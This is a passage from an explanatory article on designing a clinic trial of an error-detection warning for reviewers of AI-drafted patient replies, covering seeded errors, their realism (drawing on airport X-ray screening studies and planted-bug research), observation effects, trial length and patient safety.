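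A clinic that plants only wrong doses may teach reviewers both with and without warnings to check doses. Those without warnings would improve, which would hide some of the warning's benefit, and both groups might still overlook omissions. Planting a mix of errors similar to the one that occurs naturally reduces this problem.

These experiments used images, and reading a draft is a different task. A clinic can test for the effect directly by putting errors in one draft in twenty for part of the trial and in one in five for the other part. If the catch rates differ much, it should trust the catch rate from the part with fewer errors more.

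### Are seeded errors realistic?

Seeded errors can be too easy to spot because they look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 test images. The screeners judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for weapons the software had projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those it had projected onto a bag. Someone seeding an error in a clinical text would make a similar mistake by changing "5 mg" to "10 mg" but leaving "half of your 10 mg tablet" in the next sentence.

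Seeded errors can also be too hard to catch. McAleese and colleagues found that the bugs their contractors planted were more severe than ChatGPT's natural bugs and harder for people to catch. The contractors had been asked to plant bugs that an AI critic would sometimes miss. The natural bugs were also unusually easy, because a person had already found each of them.

McAleese and colleagues tested whether their planted bugs were obvious by training models to tell altered code from unaltered code, and small models struggled. A clinic could more simply mix planted errors with real ones from old drafts and ask a colleague to pick out the planted ones.

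In the airport study, Buser and colleagues compared the projected images with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the same screeners. Screeners found a smaller share of the real items (79%) than of the projected ones, but those who did better on projected images also did better in the covert tests. Seeded errors are therefore more reliable for comparing two groups than for estimating how many real errors escape.

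### Observation and time

Reviewers who know that a trial is under way may check more carefully than usual. Keeping the trial secret would avoid this, but staff could reasonably object to being deceived. A compromise is to tell everyone that test drafts will appear over the next few months, without saying when or how many.

A short session has a similar problem even if nobody feels watched, because attention probably wanders less in a novel half-hour experiment than during the 80th draft of an ordinary afternoon. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention.

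People also start to ignore repeated warnings within days. But Penda's tool had little effect on treatment errors in its first month and did better after coaching and technical fixes. A trial of a few days could therefore overestimate or underestimate a warning's effect. The clinic should run the trial for at least several weeks and compare the first week with the last.

### Keeping patients safe

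The fairest time for a trial is during the launch, when the clinic can give the warning to half of its reviewers first and to the rest later. The reviewers who wait carry on as before, whereas it is harder to justify switching off a warning that people already rely on.

Some errors are too dangerous to let through for the sake of a trial. When a clinician in the group without warnings presses send, the software can record the decision but hold any reply that the detector has silently flagged. A second clinician, who can see the flag, then checks the reply. In the example, this would mean 130 extra checks per 1,000 drafts, or a little over four hours at two minutes each. The first clinician shouldn't see these corrections during the trial, because people who know that someone will catch their mistakes may check less carefully. Someone outside the project should look at the results partway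 through and be able to stop the trial if one group is letting through more serious errors than the other.

Seeded errors must never reach a patient. The safest method is to put drafts for fictitious patients in the queue. If the clinic alters real drafts instead, the software has to block the altered versions and return the originals for a fresh review, since they may contain errors of their own. Airports follow the same rule when they test screeners by projecting an image of a weapon onto a real bag's X-ray. After reporting the weapon, the screener must examine the X-ray again without it.

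### After the trial

The results apply to the detector and drafting model that the clinic tested. When either changes, the clinic can run the detector on stored drafts with seeded errors to see whether it still finds them, without using any reviewers' time. But a new drafting model will make different mistakes, so the clinic also needs to collect errors from the new model's output. Only another trial with reviewers can show whether they now rely on the warning more or less.

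Test drafts also become less useful as reviewers learn to recognise them. The airport replaced at least a tenth of its test images every year, yet the share that screeners found kept rising over the four years. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had become better at finding weapons or had started to recognise the images.
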